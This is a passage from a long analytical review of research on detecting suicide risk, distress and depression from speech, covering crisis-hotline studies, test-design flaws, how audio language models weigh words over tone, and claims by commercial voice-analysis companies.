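A crisis might be audible in the voice even if everyday discontent is not. Listeners agree more about intense voices than mild ones, and stress that puts the body on alert seems to change the voice more than low mood does.

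The voice might also help identify people at risk who don't say so. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Exploratory Deep Learning Approach for Predicting Subsequent Suicidal Acts* that hotline callers need time to trust the operator and may conceal things or answer flippantly until they do. Operators can also find it hard to ask. If a caller says "I'm fine" and the operator moves on, the caller's tone may be the only remaining clue.

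### How often people deny suicidal thoughts

McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled studies that compared what people had said about suicidal thoughts with whether they later died by suicide. Only 41% of those who died had expressed such thoughts. Some of the other 59% may have answered honestly and become suicidal later, since years could pass between being asked and dying. Still, an assistant that waited for users to mention suicide would probably miss many of those at risk.

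To identify people who hide suicidal thoughts, software would have to detect signs in the voice that their words don't reveal. Researchers can't easily test this, because their labels usually depend on what callers say. Suppose a woman who is planning suicide tells the operator that she isn't, and the operator records a low risk. Software trained on operators' assessments learns to treat her voice as low-risk. If it flags her as high-risk anyway, researchers count the correct warning as a false alarm.

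Most crisis-line studies test how accurately a model predicts an operator's assessment, which is different from how accurately it predicts what the caller will do.

### Predicting what experts hear

*Using Vocal Characteristics To Classify Psychological Distress in Adult Helpline Callers* (Iyer, Nedeljkovic and Meyer, 2022), an Australian study, reports the highest accuracy in a test that used different callers for training and testing. The researchers used 120 calls to a suicide call-back service and an emergency line. Six psychologists picked out 1,177 segments and rated the caller's distress in each from 0 to 10. The researchers divided the segments into low and high distress at a rating of 4, the usual threshold for follow-up care.

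Their software measured features such as loudness, breathiness and roughness in 40-millisecond slices. They tested it on each caller after training it on the other 119. It correctly classified 728 of 754 low-distress segments (97%) and 382 of 423 high-distress segments (90%).

These results are hard to reconcile with other details in the paper. In a preliminary model, the vocal measures accounted for only about 15% of the variation in distress. In the final model, 68% of the reduction in error came from adjustments for individual callers. A model shouldn't have an adjustment for a caller who was not in its training data, so it is unclear how the software did so well on new callers. The paper also describes about 75,500 slices as low-distress in one place and high-distress in another.

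The errors may be more useful than the accuracy figures. Many misclassified segments came from very anxious callers who whispered or spoke softly. People may also whisper to a voice assistant at night while their family sleeps nearby. Distressed men spoke louder, while distressed women sounded breathier and less clear.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Feature Fusion for Emotion Analysis and Suicide Risk Differentiation*, studied 105 callers to a hotline in Beijing. Three experts labelled the emotion in short clips of each caller. The researchers trained a classifier on 84 callers and tested it on the other 21. The classifier found 88% of the clips with negative emotion and had an F1 score of 79%. Software that called every clip negative would have scored 63%. A simpler classifier had a lower F1 score, 77%, but classified slightly more clips correctly (77% against 75%).

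An earlier paper on the same recordings, *Fine-grained Speech Sentiment Analysis in Chinese Psychological Support Hotlines* (2024), reports that 10,856 of the 20,630 clips (53%) had no negative emotion. People who call a suicide hotline evidently don't sound upset all the time. A detector that heard one random clip of a few seconds could easily miss the distress, even if it always agreed with the experts.

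Negative emotion is also very different from suicide risk. In *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers*, Su, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate two levels of risk among callers to a hotline in northwest China. Low-risk callers had suicidal thoughts but no plan. High-risk callers had a plan and were preparing or starting to act on it within 72 hours, or had attempted suicide in the past two weeks.

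The researchers kept 164 of 525 calls, choosing those in which the risk was clear and two raters agreed on it. They extracted 273 clips of callers talking about suicide and put all the clips from each call in either the training set or the test set. The best of four algorithms classified 75% of the test clips correctly and identified 76% of the high-risk ones. The other three classified between 58% and 63% correctly. Choosing the best algorithm by its test result tends to exaggerate how well it will do on new calls. No algorithm classified more than 49% of clips correctly with a more basic set of acoustic measures.

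Some of the 75% may have come from recognising callers' age or sex instead of how they felt. Callers aged 12 to 18 produced 43% of the high-risk clips but only 26% of the low-risk ones, and more of the high-risk clips came from male callers. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for age or sex.

Every caller in the test had talked about suicide clearly enough for two raters to agree on the risk. Tone might matter most for callers who hide a suicide plan, but they would have been left out or counted as low-risk.

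### How a test can flatter the software

Some of the highest scores come from easier tests. In *Psychological Crisis Detection in Crisis Hotline Chats*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues report an F1 score of about 0.92 for sorting callers to a Wuhan hotline into no crisis, mild crisis and severe crisis. They had 81 calls, only 20 of which involved a crisis, and cut the callers' speech into five-second clips. They divided these clips between training and testing, and the paper doesn't mention keeping each caller's clips together, so the same caller may appear in both.

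The 20 crisis callers produced 2,749 clips, or about 137 each. If the researchers divided these at random, the software would have trained on about 110 clips of each caller before it classified the rest. As with Anna's recordings in the previous section, it could then have recognised the speaker instead of the crisis, so 0.92 is a poor guide to how well it would classify a new caller.

The choice of recordings can matter just as much. *Unlocking the Emotional States of High-Risk Suicide Callers through Speech Analysis* (Nfissi, Bouachir and colleagues, 2024) presents a classifier from Concordia University in Montreal that became known for recognising anger 100% of the time. The researchers trained it on both suicide-hotline calls and actors' recordings because the calls contained too few examples of anger and fear. On the combined recordings, however, it recognised 72% of angry clips, 82%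 of fearful or worried ones, 78% of neutral ones and 77% of sad ones.

News reports differ on which recordings produced the 100% figure. Hospital News' *Can AI speech analysis assess and prevent potential suicide?* attributes it to "professionally recorded segments", which suggests the actors' recordings. New Atlas' *AI voice analysis gives suicide hotline workers an emotional dashboard* attributes it to real calls. The university repository restricts access to the paper, so most readers can't check.

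Hospital News' version is more plausible, since acted anger is often exaggerated. If it is right, and both figures come from the same test, the rate for angry callers must have been below 72% to bring the combined figure down that far. If New Atlas is right, the 100% probably comes from too few clips to show that the software is reliable, because anger was scarce in the calls. Neither version supports the claim that software can reliably detect anger in people who call a suicide hotline, and a caller can be angry without being suicidal.

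### How much does tone add to the words?

In *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs*, Chiba, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared words and tone on the same calls. Two senior hotline assessors sorted 154 Chinese calls, averaging 39 minutes each, into no crisis, low crisis, and medium-to-high crisis. The researchers divided the calls into five groups and tested their software on each group after training it on the other four.

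In the most successful version, an audio language model first generated notes on how the caller's voice sounded. For a caller who said she had been forced out of her student dormitory, for example, it described sobbing and a trembling voice. The researchers inserted these notes into the transcript and trained a text model on the result to judge the level of crisis.

| Information given to the software | Macro-F1 |
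|---|---|
| Standard acoustic measures of the caller's voice | 0.47 |
| Recording, through an audio language model | 0.55 |
| Transcript | 0.76 |
| Transcript and the output of an emotion encoder | 0.76 |
| Transcript and written notes about the voice | 0.80 |

Guessing would score about 0.33, so the acoustic measures contained some information. But the transcript scored far higher, and adding notes about the voice raised the score by only 0.04. That gain could be partly luck, because scores typically varied by 0.06 to 0.09 between the five test groups.

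The comparison may understate what the voice contains. The acoustic measures summarise a long conversation in one set of numbers, which could hide a minute of sobbing. The audio language model did worse than the text model even though it received both words and tone, so it was evidently not fully using the recording. Chiba and colleagues suggest that such models tend to neglect prosody unless they are specially trained. The assessors also judged whole conversations, in which callers described their problems at length, and this favours software that can follow the words.

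Transcripts alone can identify many high-risk calls. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) studied calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention line, where operators ask about suicidal thoughts with a standard questionnaire. The researchers counted a call as high-risk if the caller reported thoughts of a method, an intention to act or a specific plan. The recordings stayed at the helpline, where software transcribed them and removed names, and the researchers received only the text.

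Their best model used an English translation of the transcripts. Among 60 test calls, it found 16 of the 18 high-risk ones (89% sensitivity) and raised six false alarms on the other 42 (86% specificity). With only 18 high-risk calls, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 67% to 97%. The best model for the original Arabic missed six high-risk calls but raised only three false alarms.

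The models were less accurate at detecting milder suicidal thoughts, such as a wish to be dead. The same English model had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 75% for these thoughts. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues point out that people talk directly about a method or a plan, while milder thoughts sound much like the general distress that many callers describe.

The operators ask their questions during the call, so the transcripts probably contain many of the answers that determined the labels. If a caller says "yes, I have a plan," a model can identify the risk from that sentence alone. This could save an operator time or catch an answer that a tired operator forgot to act on, but it doesn't uncover a risk that the caller has hidden. An assistant that never asks about suicide would not have these answers.

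### Adolescents and ten speaking tasks

*Towards Cross-Task Suicide Risk Detection via Speech LLM* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) separates words from tone in another way, using recordings of 1,223 Chinese adolescents aged 10 to 18. Participants did not have to be helpline callers. Each completed ten speaking tasks, including reading a passage aloud, naming animals, describing faces and explaining how they manage distress. Based on a structured interview about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, 53% were classified as at risk.

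The researchers trained an audio language model on all ten tasks and tested it on participants whose recordings were not in the training data. Its average accuracy was 66%. Labeling every participant "at risk" would have been about 53% accurate.

Accuracy was highest, at 76%, when participants explained how they manage distress. In that task, the model could use both what they said and how they said it. Accuracy was 66% when they read a passage and 63% when they read words. Everyone read the same text in these two tasks, so the results are better evidence that the voice itself contains information about risk, though reading aloud also reveals how fluently someone reads.

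Voices change a lot between the ages of 10 and 18. If older participants were more often at risk, the model could have gained accuracy by estimating their age. The test group also had no more than about 120 people, so an accuracy of 66% has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points.

Like the questionnaire in Lebanon, the interview depends on honest answers. A participant who denied having suicidal thoughts would count as not at risk, whatever their voice sounded like. Li and colleagues warn that their results concern self-reported current risk and do not predict suicidal behaviour.

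### Following callers for a year

Researchers can avoid relying on what callers admit during the call by following up with them later. The Beijing hotline has done this. Its operators first assess each caller on a scale from 0 to 16 that covers suicidal plans, hopelessness, depression, earlier attempts and other risk factors, and they count 8 or more as high risk. Over the following year, they phone callers again and ask whether they have attempted suicide. If they can't reach a caller, they ask relatives.

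Song and colleagues used these follow-ups for 1,549 people who called between 2015 and 2017. They split each call, about an hour long on average, into 30-second chunks and converted the sound to vectors with the Whisper speech encoder. They then trained a second network to combine the chunks and predict both the operator's scores and whether the caller would show suicidal behaviour within 12 months.

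Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis*, used records of 1,284 callers from the same hotline. They had a language model summarise each transcript and predict suicidal behaviour from the summary, then compared its predictions with those of software that used the recordings.

| Study | Basis of the prediction | F1 for later suicidal behaviour |
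|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Operators' scale | About 69% |
| Song and colleagues | Recording | 71% |
| Chen and colleagues | Operators' scale | 49% |
| Chen and colleagues | Recording, best of five models | About 69% |
| Chen and colleagues | Transcript summary and operators' scale | 76% |

In both studies, software that used the recordings predicted later behaviour at least as well as the operators' scale. This is the best evidence so far that a recording contains information about risk that the operator's score misses, but it doesn't show that the information is in the tone. As in the study of Texas students, the encoder can detect some of the words, and an hour of conversation with a crisis worker contains many.

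The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The same operators' scale scored about 69% in one study and 49% in the other. Chen and colleagues tested on only 46 callers, so each caller changes accuracy by about two percentage points, and a seven-point lead in F1 could depend on a few of them.

F1 scores also depend on how common the outcome is in the test group. If half of the callers in a test later show suicidal behaviour, software that flags everyone has an F1 score of 67% for detecting them. An F1 score in the low seventies is therefore less impressive than it sounds unless the outcome was much rarer. Song and colleagues note that in practice most people a scale labels high-risk do not go on to attempt suicide.

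Wang and colleagues tested tone more directly. They applied their emotion classifier to another 46 callers, 22 of whom showed suicidal behaviour in the following year. Those 22 callers averaged 37 negative clips per call, compared with 30 for the others. Their emotions also changed slightly more from clip to clip. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.38 and p = 0.22).

Wang and colleagues nevertheless suggest that emotional fluctuations could become a new marker of suicide risk. Their data don't support this yet, though 46 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The data do show that a classifier can agree well with experts about which clips sound negative and still fail to separate callers who will later attempt suicide from those who won't.

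The follow-up method has problems too. Callers who conceal suicidal thoughts may also conceal an attempt. In addition, the hotline tries to prevent attempts. When a caller is in immediate danger, the operator may draw up a safety plan or contact the family or the police. If this works, the caller doesn't attempt suicide, and the researchers count a correct warning as a false alarm.

None of these analyses isolates the callers needed to settle the question about concealment. Researchers could take everyone who denied suicidal thoughts to the operator, find those who attempted suicide in the following year, and check whether the software had flagged a larger share of them than of the rest. The software would have to use tone alone, since an hour-long transcript may contain other clues. The group would be small and the follow-up difficult, but a good result would be far stronger evidence for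 listening to tone than another high score against operators' ratings.

### Signs of depression in speech

Depression lasts for weeks, so software has more chances to detect it than a crisis that may pass within hours. Depression often slows a person's movements, including those that produce speech. Depressed people tend to pause for longer, speak more slowly and vary their pitch less, which makes them sound flat. Their vowels may also become less distinct because the tongue and jaw move less.

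The differences between groups are modest. Iyer and colleagues describe an earlier study of recorded interviews in which depressed people's vowels were 0.43 standard deviations less distinct than other people's. If the measure follows a bell curve in both groups, the best cut-off would correctly classify only about 59% of people in a sample where half were depressed.

Vocal signs of depression can conflict with those of acute distress. Iyer and colleagues describe another study in which 16 people with head and neck cancer spoke at a higher pitch when they expressed distress.

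Software that combines many vocal features does better than a single measure. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) tested a product from the US company Kintsugi. A total of 14,898 adults recorded at least 25 seconds of speech and completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about depression symptoms over the past two weeks. The researchers trained the software on data from 10,442 of them and tested it on the other 4,456. It had a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5% for detecting scores of 10 or more out of 27, which indicate at least moderate depression.

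This result is much stronger than the near-zero correlations between prosody and momentary mood in the German read-aloud study. A questionnaire about the past two weeks covers a more stable state than momentary mood, and the software could use lasting differences between people's voices, including any that go with age or poor health. The accuracy is also unlikely to be due to chance, because the test included thousands of participants. But the software missed 29% of the people whose answers indicated depression, and anyone who played down their symptoms on the questionnaire counted as not depressed. The accuracy figures also don't measure how well the software would detect a suicidal crisis.

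In the United States, companies that market software to screen patients for depression generally need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Kintsugi sought authorisation but shut down before getting it, and released much of its technology for others to use. The closure isn't evidence that the tool doesn't work, since companies can fail for reasons unrelated to accuracy. But developers who download the software now get a model whose error rates are published but which no regulator has decided is accurate enough for patients.

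### Crisis callers and people asking for recipes

A developer might install the best of these classifiers in a kitchen speaker, where a user asks for a lentil soup recipe in a strained voice. Even if the published accuracy were correct for crisis calls, the developer could learn little from it about how the classifier would classify this request.

The first difference is who is speaking. People who call a crisis line have already decided they need help, and classifiers trained on their calls learn to separate more troubled callers from less troubled ones. In the Chinese study of two risk levels, even the low-risk group had suicidal thoughts. A classifier trained on crisis calls has had little or no training on people making everyday requests. It would still have to score each of them, and the crisis-line tests don't show what those scores would be.

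The proportion of people at risk also differs. About 30% of the Lebanese calls were high-risk, and 64% of the calls that Chiba and colleagues used involved some level of crisis. The proportion is surely far lower among people asking a voice assistant for recipes, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

Voice assistants also have much less speech to analyze. Crisis calls in these studies often lasted more than half an hour, with a trained person asking questions and waiting for the answers. A recipe request takes about three seconds and seldom mentions feelings. Transcripts provided most of the useful information in the crisis-line studies, so with nearly all of the relevant words missing, the software would have to rely on the sound of the voice, which is less informative.

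A home assistant does have some advantages. Telephone recordings cut off much of the sound, and Su and colleagues suspect that this is why their basic acoustic measures failed. A modern smart speaker or phone can record more detail. It may also pick up the same person's voice every day, which would allow comparisons with how that person usually sounds.

Some people also talk to assistants much as they would to a helpline. A user who spends an hour at night telling a voice assistant about a divorce gives it plenty of words as well as tone, and the crisis-line results are more relevant to that conversation than to the recipe request. But the user may expect something different from a machine, and may tell it more or less than they would tell a stranger on the phone. To find out how well the software works in such conversations, a developer would need recordings of them and an independent assessment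 of the users.

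## Do current voice assistants notice how a user sounds?

Current audio language models can usually detect a strongly emotional voice, but they often miss a milder emotion unless the words also express it. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues tested eight models on questions asked in a mildly frustrated voice. When the wording was neutral, no model labelled more than 3.1% of these recordings as frustrated.

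The software in the crisis-line studies only assessed the caller. An assistant built on an audio language model has to answer the user's question, which it can often do without using their tone of voice.

### Eight models and a frustrated voice

Luo and colleagues' 353 tasks cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and following instructions. A language model rewrote each one to sound impatient without changing the task. One rewritten maths problem began "Seriously, can you just actually read this carefully". The same synthetic speaker read all four combinations of wording and voice.

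The models answered the tasks. In a separate test, the researchers told them to ignore the words and label the tone of voice neutral or frustrated. Ten people chose between the same two labels for 15-second excerpts from 50 of the tasks. The table gives the share of these excerpts that people and models labelled frustrated.

| Wording | Voice | Ten listeners | Eight models (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
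| Neutral | Neutral | 25% | 0–4% |
| Neutral | Frustrated | 56% | 0–2% |
| Frustrated | Neutral | 38% | 42–62% |
| Frustrated | Frustrated | 63% | 48–66% |

A frustrated voice with neutral wording raised the listeners' figure by 31 points but did not raise any model's. Frustrated wording in a neutral voice raised the listeners' figure by 13 points and the models' figures by 42 to 60, despite the instruction to ignore the words.

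The listeners were right 65.3% of the time on the neutrally worded excerpts. They detected frustration with a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 75%. The models were right 48% to 50% of the time because they labelled nearly every excerpt neutral.

The models can detect some emotion in a voice. To check this, Luo and colleagues played eight models 96 recordings of actors speaking bland sentences with strong anger, and 96 neutral ones. Seven of the models labelled between 73% and 100% of the angry clips as frustrated, while the eighth, Muse Spark 1.3, labelled 21%. None labelled a neutral clip as frustrated. However, the recordings come from RAVDESS, which Hu and colleagues list among the collections that developers use to train and test audio language models. Some of the eight models may have trained on these clips, which would make the check easier than it looks.

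The two results probably differ partly because of emotional intensity. Luo and colleagues asked the speech generator for a "strongly frustrated" voice, but it produced a subtle one. Software that rates arousal scored the frustrated version higher in 76% of pairs, but the average rose only from 0.512 to 0.548. The classifier emotion2vec+, which did poorly on podcast clips, gave "neutral" as its top label for 82% of the frustrated-voice recordings, so a developer who had used it instead of an audio language model would also have missed most of them.

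Two models also took an easier test, in which they received both versions of a task and had to pick the more frustrated one. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was right in 50 of 100 trials, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro in 53. Gemini picked the second clip 94% of the time.

The frustrated voice had no detectable effect on how many tasks seven of the eight models got right, which is what a frustrated user would want for a maths question. The exception was MiMo-V2.6-Flash, whose accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points with the frustrated voice, even though it almost never labelled that voice frustrated. Tone can evidently affect a model's answers even when the model doesn't report it, so asking a model how someone sounds doesn't fully test whether the sound affects its answers.

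The study covers one mild emotion, in English, in voices from a single speech generator. Sobbing would sound far less ordinary than these recordings, and the acted-anger result suggests that most of the models would detect it. The study has no recordings like the user's flat "No, I'm fine". A flat voice is lower in arousal than a neutral one, whereas the frustrated recordings were slightly higher. Luo and colleagues also did not test any models from OpenAI, Amazon or Anthropic, and they accessed the commercial models through developer interfaces, which may behave differently from consumer products.

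### Where the sound gets lost

A model could miss the frustration in a user's voice because it never picks up that information or because it picks it up but doesn't use it. Luo and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and MiMo-Audio-7B, the two models whose internal workings can be inspected.

At each layer, such a model represents a recording as lists of numbers. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell the neutral voice from the frustrated one using only those numbers. If the probe works on tasks it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information about the voice. The probe's score is the share of pairs in which it rates the frustrated recording as more frustrated than the neutral recording of the same task.

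The frustrated voice spoke faster, and its recording was the shorter one for 234 of the 353 tasks. A probe that measured nothing but length would therefore have been right 66% of the time. To remove this advantage, the researchers averaged two figures:

probe accuracy = ½ × (share correct where the frustrated recording is shorter + share correct where it is longer)

A probe that always chose the shorter recording now scores ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as guessing.

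| Stage of processing | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | MiMo-Audio-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the audio encoder | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Last stage before the language model | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Middle of the language model, during the recording | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| End of the language model, at the point of answering | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the signal enters both models but weakens before they answer. The two models seem to fail in different ways. MiMo-Audio loses most of the information before it reaches the language model, and its final score could be due to chance (95% interval 0.48 to 0.59). Qwen2.5-Omni still has some of the information when it answers (95% interval 0.56 to 0.67), yet it labelled none of the neutrally worded frustrated recordings as frustrated. Further training might get Qwen2.5-Omni to use the information it retains, but MiMo-Audio would first need a better way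 of passing sound to its language model.

The signal was also weak to begin with. Even the best layers only roughly matched a probe using 18 ordinary acoustic measures, which scored 0.67. The experiment can't show what would happen to a stronger signal, such as a trembling voice.

The voice had more influence when the wording already expressed frustration. Among the pairs whose voices differed most in arousal, the frustrated voice raised the share of "frustrated" labels by 5.4 percentage points with frustrated wording and by 0.2 points with neutral wording. If distress works the same way, these models would use a user's tone mainly when the user had already mentioned a problem. Tone could then help them judge how serious the problem was, but it would not help them detect distress in a user who says everything is fine.

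### Words over tone

Other studies have also found that models rely more on words than on how the voice sounds. Bartelds and colleagues describe one in which a synthetic voice had one characteristic while the words suggested another, and the models tended to report what the words suggested. In a second study, four models relied on the words far more than the prosody, even when the researchers told them to judge from prosody alone. When the words carry no emotion, models tend to answer "neutral" however the voice sounds.

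One explanation is that developers usually build an audio language model by adding sound to a language model trained only on text, and the finished model may keep relying on words. This could also help explain why Qwen2.5-Omni-7B did almost as well on podcast transcripts as on the recordings.

*Represented but Ignored* (2026) compares how models respond to a transcript, a recording, and a transcript with a short written cue such as "(with sadness)". The emotion test used acted sentences whose punctuation did not reveal the emotion. The models did better with the recording than with the plain transcript, and better still with the written cue, so they can use information about tone when it is written down.

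This supports the workaround of running a separate emotion classifier and adding its output to the transcript. Written notes about the voice also gave the best result in Chiba and colleagues' study of Chinese crisis calls. But the cues in *Represented but Ignored* matched each recording's emotion label, whereas a real classifier would often name the wrong emotion. A model that relies on written cues would then repeat the classifier's mistakes.

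Giving more weight to words than to tone of voice is often sensible. In the study of Texas students, words predicted speakers' self-reported feelings much better than prosodic measures did. An assistant that relied mostly on words would do reasonably well with users who talk openly about their feelings, but would fail those who don't.

A model can also be wrong when the voice seems clear to people. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* describes a clip in which six listeners all heard fear, but Google's Gemini 3 labeled it "happy" and gave an explanation supporting that label. One clip can't show how often this happens, but a model can evidently give a fluent explanation even when it has misinterpreted the voice.

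### Distress in role-played therapy

Hu and colleagues tested audio language models on distress itself, using CBT-Audio, their recordings of role-played therapy. Ten openly available models rated each turn from 1 (calm) to 5 (overwhelmed), once from the recording, once from the transcript, and once from both. The models also received a transcript of the three preceding turns.

Using the same model for all three versions is important. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a text-only model, gpt-5.2, and an audio-capable one, gpt-audio-1.5, received identical transcripts and no audio. Their accuracy differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. On one collection, though, gpt-audio-1.5 made fewer errors on clips whose words and voice conflicted, and gpt-5.2 did not. If Hu and colleagues had compared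 an audio model with a separate text model, they could have mistaken such a difference for an effect of the voice.

Eight of the ten models had a lower average error when given the recording as well as the transcript, and the improvement was statistically significant in four. The table gives those four models' average distance from the reference label, in levels on the five-point scale.

| Model | Transcript | Recording | Both |
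|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.746 | 0.824 | 0.720 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.873 | 0.785 | 0.813 |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 1.133 | 1.062 | 0.987 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.143 | 1.156 | 1.106 |

The gains range from 0.026 to 0.146 levels. With 1,802 turns, even a very small gain can be statistically significant. The test also treated the turns as independent, although many come from the same session, so the gains may be less certain than they appear. One of the other models, SALMONN-7B, did significantly worse with both the audio and the transcript than with the transcript alone.

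Two of the turns show how tone can help or mislead. In one, a patient rates the anxiety of starting a car at nine, but speaks calmly and laughs. The reference label is 1. Three of the stronger models rated the turn 3 or 4 from the transcript and 1 or 2 from the recording. In the other, a patient who has just finished a difficult exercise says "I feel proud" in a lifted voice. The label is again 1, but the models rated the turn 1 or 2 from the transcript and 3 from the recording.

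Hu and colleagues suggest that the models mistook the emotion in the proud voice for distress. The instructions may have contributed, because they called the rating the patient's "emotional intensity" even though its five levels described distress. An assistant that made this mistake would respond to good news with concern.

The gains may partly reflect how the reference labels were made, since they are based on descriptions of the recordings by OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5. When another audio model receives the same recording, its rating may move closer to the label because it estimates distress better, but also because it responds to the sound as gpt-audio-1.5 does, mistakes included. A model with only the transcript can't benefit from shared mistakes about the sound.

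The labels also depended on how the researchers asked for them. When gpt-audio-1.5 chose a number directly, its answers clustered, especially at the lowest level. The descriptions produced a wider spread, which Hu and colleagues considered better for testing models. But a wider spread isn't necessarily more accurate, and the direct method might have given many turns lower labels.

The five experts' ratings provide a separate check, but the experts agreed with one another only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.439, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, and two experts chose the same level for about half the clips. The experts' median rating was within one level of the label for 81.4% of clips. This is a loose test on a five-point scale, because a program that always answered 3 would be within one level of every label from 2 to 4.

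The experts' median rating differed from the label by 0.856 levels on average, about six times the largest of the four significant gains from adding sound. A gain can still be real when the labels are noisy, because random errors tend to cancel out over many clips, but errors that gpt-audio-1.5 shares with the models being tested would not.

Hu and colleagues also found that the models ranked similarly on the expert-rated clips and on the full collection, with a rank correlation of 0.882, so the labels are probably good enough to identify the better models. Testing whether the voice helps would require comparing each model's ratings with the experts', once with the recording and once without. The current results show only that several models use something in the recording, and that it brings their ratings closer to another audio model's ratings of role-played distress.

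### Assistants in live conversation

A model can rate distress correctly and still not act on it. Bartelds and colleagues therefore tested commercial systems that take in speech and answer in speech, using scenarios such as the dropped 911 call, and judged each system by the action it took after several turns. They concluded, in the words of their title, that real-time voice AI "hears but does not listen".

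Hume AI, an American company that sells voice analysis, ran a much larger comparison. It describes the test in *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), published on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The test covers more than 40 voice models and includes 48,000 human ratings of systems that answer speech with speech. Some of these systems recognised emotion very well but struggled to respond naturally. Others relied largely on the words. Hume gives the example of a bank's assistant that asks whether a customer recognises a suspicious payment. A hesitant "yes" should prompt another question, but many current models would treat it like a confident one.

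Hume makes money by helping companies fix such problems, so it has an interest in finding them. But its results agree with those of the academic studies, and they suggest that assistants differ widely. Hume's website lists overall scores for five systems, including Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live (3.76) and OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 (3.74), but none from Amazon or Anthropic. Each score combines several qualities, so a high score doesn't mean that the system responds well to a distressed voice.

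*Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) points out that existing audio tests focus on understanding and dialogue quality. They don't follow a model through a long, emotional conversation about the user's mental health. This is a serious gap because some of the people who rely most on voice assistants, such as older adults living alone, are also at higher risk of mental health problems. People may also turn to voice because they are too upset to type. The assistant's own tone also affects the user in such a conversation, and a transcript doesn't record it.

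*Beyond Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured users' satisfaction with a voice assistant, not their distress. In the study, 49 people talked to three versions of the assistant. One was warm and quick, one was flat with an added 4.5-second delay, and one was irritable with a nine-second delay and a noisy voice. Features of the users' speech correlated with their reported satisfaction.

These labels have the advantage of coming from the speakers themselves. But the three versions were so different that the software may partly have detected which one a person was using. Someone who has waited nine seconds for an irrelevant answer might speak more slowly or repeat a command regardless of how they feel. The software might do less well when everyone uses the same ordinary assistant and users are unhappy for other reasons.

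Company policy or the law may also limit what an assistant infers. According to *Audio Modality Speaker Identification and Emotion Inference Restrictions*, a summary on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, OpenAI restricted its model GPT-4o from identifying people by voice and from analysing and reporting their emotions from how they sound. OpenAI has released newer voice models since GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the restriction may not apply to its current products.

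Such a restriction makes tests harder to interpret. If an assistant answers "neutral" when someone asks how a speaker sounds, it may have detected nothing, or it may have learned not to comment on people's emotions. The second explanation is unlikely for seven of the eight models in the frustration study, because they readily labelled acted anger, but it is harder to rule out for Muse Spark 1.3, which usually didn't label it. To find out what a restricted assistant detects, researchers would have to look for changes in what it does, as Bartelds and colleagues did.

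### Companies that sell readings of the voice

Developers can buy information about a user's tone. Hume AI's *Introducing the first audio-native decision model* advertises the Audio Decisions API, which answers questions about a recording, such as "What emotion is the customer exhibiting?" A developer can ask for a choice among options, a yes or no, or a position on a scale. The service returns probabilities and, according to Hume, doesn't rely on a transcript. Hume describes the model as the intelligence of "millions of human listeners", which is a claim about the source of the labels, not about accuracy.

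Hume AI's *The Science of What a Voice Reveals* states that "emotional meaning is defined by what human listeners perceive". This definition is sensible for testing whether a synthetic voice sounds warm, since the aim is for listeners to hear warmth. It works less well for detecting distress, because software can match listeners' ratings and still miss what speakers report feeling, as El-Tawil and colleagues found for arousal.

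Hume also argues that listeners can identify dozens of states with high agreement, including "suppressed frustration". Listeners who agree on that label could still be wrong, because it implies that the speaker is hiding a feeling, and only the speaker could confirm that.

Canary Speech, another American company, sells voice analysis for medical use. Its behavioural health model, released in January 2026, screens adults for major depressive disorder and generalised anxiety disorder using at least 40 seconds of conversation. The instructions call for a quiet room, the patient's consent and a microphone within three feet of the patient's mouth. A clinician must review the result and remains responsible for any diagnosis. In June, Canary Speech (2026) announced that Canary Ambient, a version for online medical appointments, was available in Zoom's app marketplace.

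Canary Speech aims to detect a disorder. Its paper *The Future of Healthcare is Sounding Different* describes the training data as "clinically validated datasets". That phrase could refer to clinicians' diagnoses or to patients' questionnaire answers, and the two can conflict.

The same page cites an accuracy of 96% for detecting Huntington's disease. Huntington's damages control of movement, including the movements of speech, so the figure can't be applied to depression or anxiety. For depression, the American Psychiatric Association's *Vocal Biomarkers for Mental Health* cites a review in which accuracy ranged from 78% to 96%. Kintsugi's tool had sensitivity and specificity both below that range in its test on thousands of adults.

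Canary Speech's *Improving our health, one voice at a time* claims that Canary Ambient detects conditions "before observable symptoms". Clinicians diagnose depression from its symptoms, so to support this claim Canary would have to follow people who had no symptoms when the software flagged them, and show that they later became depressed more often than people it had not flagged. The company also promises to replace subjective measurements with objective ones. The calculation may be objective, but the software learns to recognise depression from labelled examples, and the labels depend largely on what patients say about themselves.

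Canary has also released a free 45-second check for stress, anxiety and depression, according to Speech Technology's *Canary Speech Introduces Voice-Based Check-In for Mental Health*. People can take it on their own, while the professional version requires a clinician's review. Someone who gets a reassuring result after weeks of low mood might decide not to see a doctor.

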